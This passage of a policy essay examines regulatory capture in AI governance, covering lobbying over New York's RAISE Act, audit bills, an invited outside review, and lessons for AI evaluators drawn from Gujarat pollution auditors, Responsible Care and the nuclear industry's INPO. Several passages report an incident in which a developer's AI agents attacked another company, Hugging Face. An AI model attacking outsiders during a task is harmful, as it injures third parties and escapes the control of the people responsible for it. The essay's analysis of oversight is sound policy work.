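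Officials also depend on companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. Such advice can be useful and still serve the company's interests. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled a congressional hearing at which former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful knowledge of cybercrime with points that suited their employer. Laws can also rely on companies' expertise. Bogen told *Mother Jones* that the state laws passed so far ask companies to write their own safety plans and then follow them.

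Capture can also happen when people move between government and AI companies. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, but several expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

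Companies can control information by leaving things out, without saying anything false. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report on the attack omitted the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. The prompt would have helped outsiders judge how much of the blame lay with OpenAI's test, because instructions strongly affect how agents behave, as the AI Security Institute's tests showed. OpenAI may have thought the prompt unimportant.

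Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all. The counts show how often experts brought up a route, but they are weak evidence of how well it works.

A larger catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. Birhane and colleagues consider the situation an emergency, though they say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. One of their most common categories covers companies that break or stretch copyright, privacy and other laws. Breaking a law may be seriously wrong, but a company can do it without influencing the people who wrote the law.

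### Who narrowed New York's reporting rule?

The most specific allegation of capture connected with the July attack concerns New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The rewrite matched the reporting threshold to California's and cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Booth.

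The companies had a respectable argument. OpenAI said it preferred a single national framework and welcomed New York's move towards California's rules. Andreessen Horowitz has long complained that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups, which can't afford lawyers for every state. Hochul also had her own reasons to copy a law that California had already passed, since President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that month. New York still kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's.

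Bores has interests too. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), a study of 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, argues that groups that don't get what they want are more likely to call the process captured, even when everyone uses the same definition of capture. Bores lost this fight, and a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose him as its first target while he was running for Congress. That gives him a grievance, but it also shows that the fund's backers would spend heavily to influence who writes AI law.

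Two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test are fairly easy to meet here. A reporting law should presumably ensure that the state learns when a developer's agents attack another company, and the rewrite made that less likely. It is harder to show that companies caused the change. Good evidence would be a company's suggested wording reappearing in the governor's amendments, or notes showing that her staff dropped the broader triggers to satisfy a particular company. Records showing that her staff had settled on California's text before the lobbyists arrived would be strong evidence against capture. Without either kind of evidence, corrosive capture is plausible but unproven. It would also be weak capture, because New York still has a reporting duty that it lacked before.

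### Audit laws that companies support

Three state measures from 2026 concern independent audits of AI: SB 315 in Illinois, and SB 813 and AB 1405 in California. Companies affected by these measures backed two of them. Their support could mean that the measures are too weak, but a careful company may also want an audit that exposes careless rivals. Other companies may prefer a mild law now to a strict one after the next incident.

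A company's public support for regulation is a poor guide to which of these is true. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The amendments a company asks for would therefore be better evidence than its press releases. If it endorsed an audit law while quietly trying to remove the clauses that made auditors independent, that would suggest an attempt at capture. It would be hard to sustain that charge against a company that accepted an auditor it could neither choose nor dismiss.

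As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. A developer that can choose its certifier has an incentive to pick a lenient one, and the legal defence would have strengthened that incentive. Signs of capture would include developers switching certifiers after a bad report, or most of the business going to certifiers that rarely failed anyone. AB 1405, also as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. Registration makes it easier to expose bad auditors, but doesn't by itself change who hires auditors.

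One argument for private bodies comes from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which points out that AI developers are only one of many groups that might try to influence a central regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, among others, and any of them could press for "safety" rules that mostly protect their jobs. This is a good reason to worry about one powerful regulator, but it is less convincing as a defence of certifiers who depend on the companies they certify.

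### A review at the company's invitation

OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the July attack, but the reviewers don't seem to have been captured. Investigators from METR and Redwood contradicted OpenAI about why the agents attacked and published a lot that embarrassed the company. They had no legal power to demand access, so the alternative to accepting OpenAI's terms in August was probably no outside review.

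Worryingly, the investigators admit that concern about discouraging other companies affected some judgement calls. OpenAI did not have to apply pressure for this to happen, because investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be a little kinder than the evidence warrants.

To find out whether this mattered, someone would need to compare the first draft with the published report and see which requests for documents or interviews OpenAI refused. A pattern over several years would reveal more. If companies kept inviting back the reviewers who wrote gentle reports and dropped the others, the record would be biased even if every reviewer were honest. The choice of questions deserves more suspicion than the wording, because the review never covered the decision to let the June run continue.

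### Other interests

Large developers can gain from rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the cost of proving that a new drug is safe, which big companies can bear far more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to close. If a yearly AI audit cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million would spend 10%.

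Open-weight developers let anyone download their models, so they can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A rule that every developer must be able to shut its models down could amount to a ban on open weights, whether or not that was intended. Such a ban might be justified for a sufficiently dangerous model, but legislators should decide that openly.

There is little evidence that large AI developers are trying to build barriers like these. Only three of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought the idea made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. Political bargaining can also favour small companies. In Stigler's own figures on American oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. The fines in California and New York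 likewise apply only to large developers, and the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers only the largest, according to Baker Botts. Barriers are therefore more likely to come from a technical requirement than from the list of companies a law covers.

Companies that sell testing, monitoring or sandboxes benefit from almost any rule that requires their product. A law should arouse suspicion if it specifies a method only one vendor offers when it could have specified a result. Incidents also help these vendors sell. Gambit Security was right about the danger when it called the Mexican breaches a wake-up call, but its business is preventing breaches.

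Advocacy groups also have interests. In a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stricter state laws. One signatory, FAR.AI, also tests AI models and could get work from mandatory audits. Economists call a coalition of the principled and the self-interested "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The label is slightly unfair here, because an organisation can sincerely believe in audits and also be skilled at carrying them out. Legislators should still ask advocates, as they would ask a company, who would pay for a proposal and who would earn money from it.

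Governments may want control over AI for reasons other than safety. Bogen called some federal decisions arbitrary. When Anthropic released its Fable model, it was unclear for several days who could use it, and there was no established test of how much hacking ability would justify government intervention. The White House task force that wants incident reports works under the director of national intelligence. Spy agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them, while the public usually needs them fixed. If a flaw reported to the task force stayed unpatched for months while an agency used it, the reporting duty would have served the agency instead of the public.

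### What happens when someone else picks the auditor?

The best experimental evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year, and an auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

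Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, which suggests that honest reports changed the plants' behaviour.

The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package of changes, but it can't show how much each one contributed because they were made together. The central fee was also higher than plants had usually been paying, and some of the old audits may have been bad partly because auditors were paid too little to do them properly.

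### Self-regulation after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. Nash explains that trade associations tend to adopt such codes when the public considers their industry unsafe. The programme is therefore a good comparison for voluntary promises made after an AI incident.

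King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examined about 1,500 chemical companies. It found that, allowing for plant size and products, members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that membership cost little and that the programme had no way to enforce its rules.

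A company could therefore join, enjoy the better reputation and change very little. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the dangers as adverse selection (the companies that most need a better image may be keenest to join), moral hazard (members may make less effort once they have joined) and free riding (each member can leave the hard work to the others). Adverse selection could explain some of the gap that King and Lenox found. But later research that compared similar plants also found no improvement from joining, and in some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members'.

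The American nuclear industry did much better. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and grades what they find. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one or fewer by the late 1990s. Federal regulators were tightening their own rules over the same period, so the decline can't all be attributed to INPO.

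Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) attributes the success largely to operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry, which gave each of them a strong reason to care about the worst-run plants. INPO showed its grades to the assembled chief executives, who hated to come last in front of their peers. The industry's insurer also took the results into account.

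INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. INPO had complained for years about Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania, without getting much improvement. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Yet both bodies oversaw the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years without noticing that acid was eating a large hole in the reactor's lid, which workers found in 2002.

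### Choosing, paying and checking AI evaluators

Developers currently choose their own evaluators. In an AI version of the Gujarat system, they would pay into a common fund in proportion to the computing power they use, and a public body would assign evaluators from an approved list. A second team would repeat some of the work.

Random assignment works less well for AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could do the same routine job, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model. Some of them have staff who used to work for the developers. Developers would also reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen team access to their most sensitive systems. A public body could let a developer veto an evaluator for a stated security reason, and publish how often each developer used the veto. Evaluators get better as they learn a company's systems,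 so they should probably stay with one company for a couple of years before rotating.

Ending AI companies' payments to their evaluators would not be enough to prevent capture. METR accepted no payment for its review of the July attack but still needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts. A central fund can replace the fee that a Gujarati auditor feared losing, but an AI evaluator is more likely to fear losing access, and only a legal right of entry can remove that fear.

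The comparison is weakest on checking, because a technician can measure a chimney's soot again, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for whether a model would attack an outsider next month. Two honest teams can get different answers, as OpenAI and the AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. A second team can still recheck narrower facts, such as whether monitoring covered every training run or whether a flaw can still be exploited after its repair. The public body could also plant a known fault in a test system and see whether the evaluators report it.

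Spot checks also deter less because there are so few audits. If a second team checks a random fifth of reports, an evaluator who softens ten reports has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. A factory auditor could write ten reports in a few months, but if five evaluators shared ten frontier audits a year, each would need five years to write that many. With so few reports, the second team should check part of every one.

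Honest findings also need consequences. Gujarat had legal pollution limits and a regulator that could punish the worst offenders, and American reactors had a commission that could shut them down. No federal law sets a comparable safety standard for AI models. An AI evaluator can embarrass a company by publishing an unfavorable report, but the company still decides whether to stop. The shared fate that helped INPO is also weaker in AI. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies that lost little by helping each other, but AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain from a rival's disgrace.
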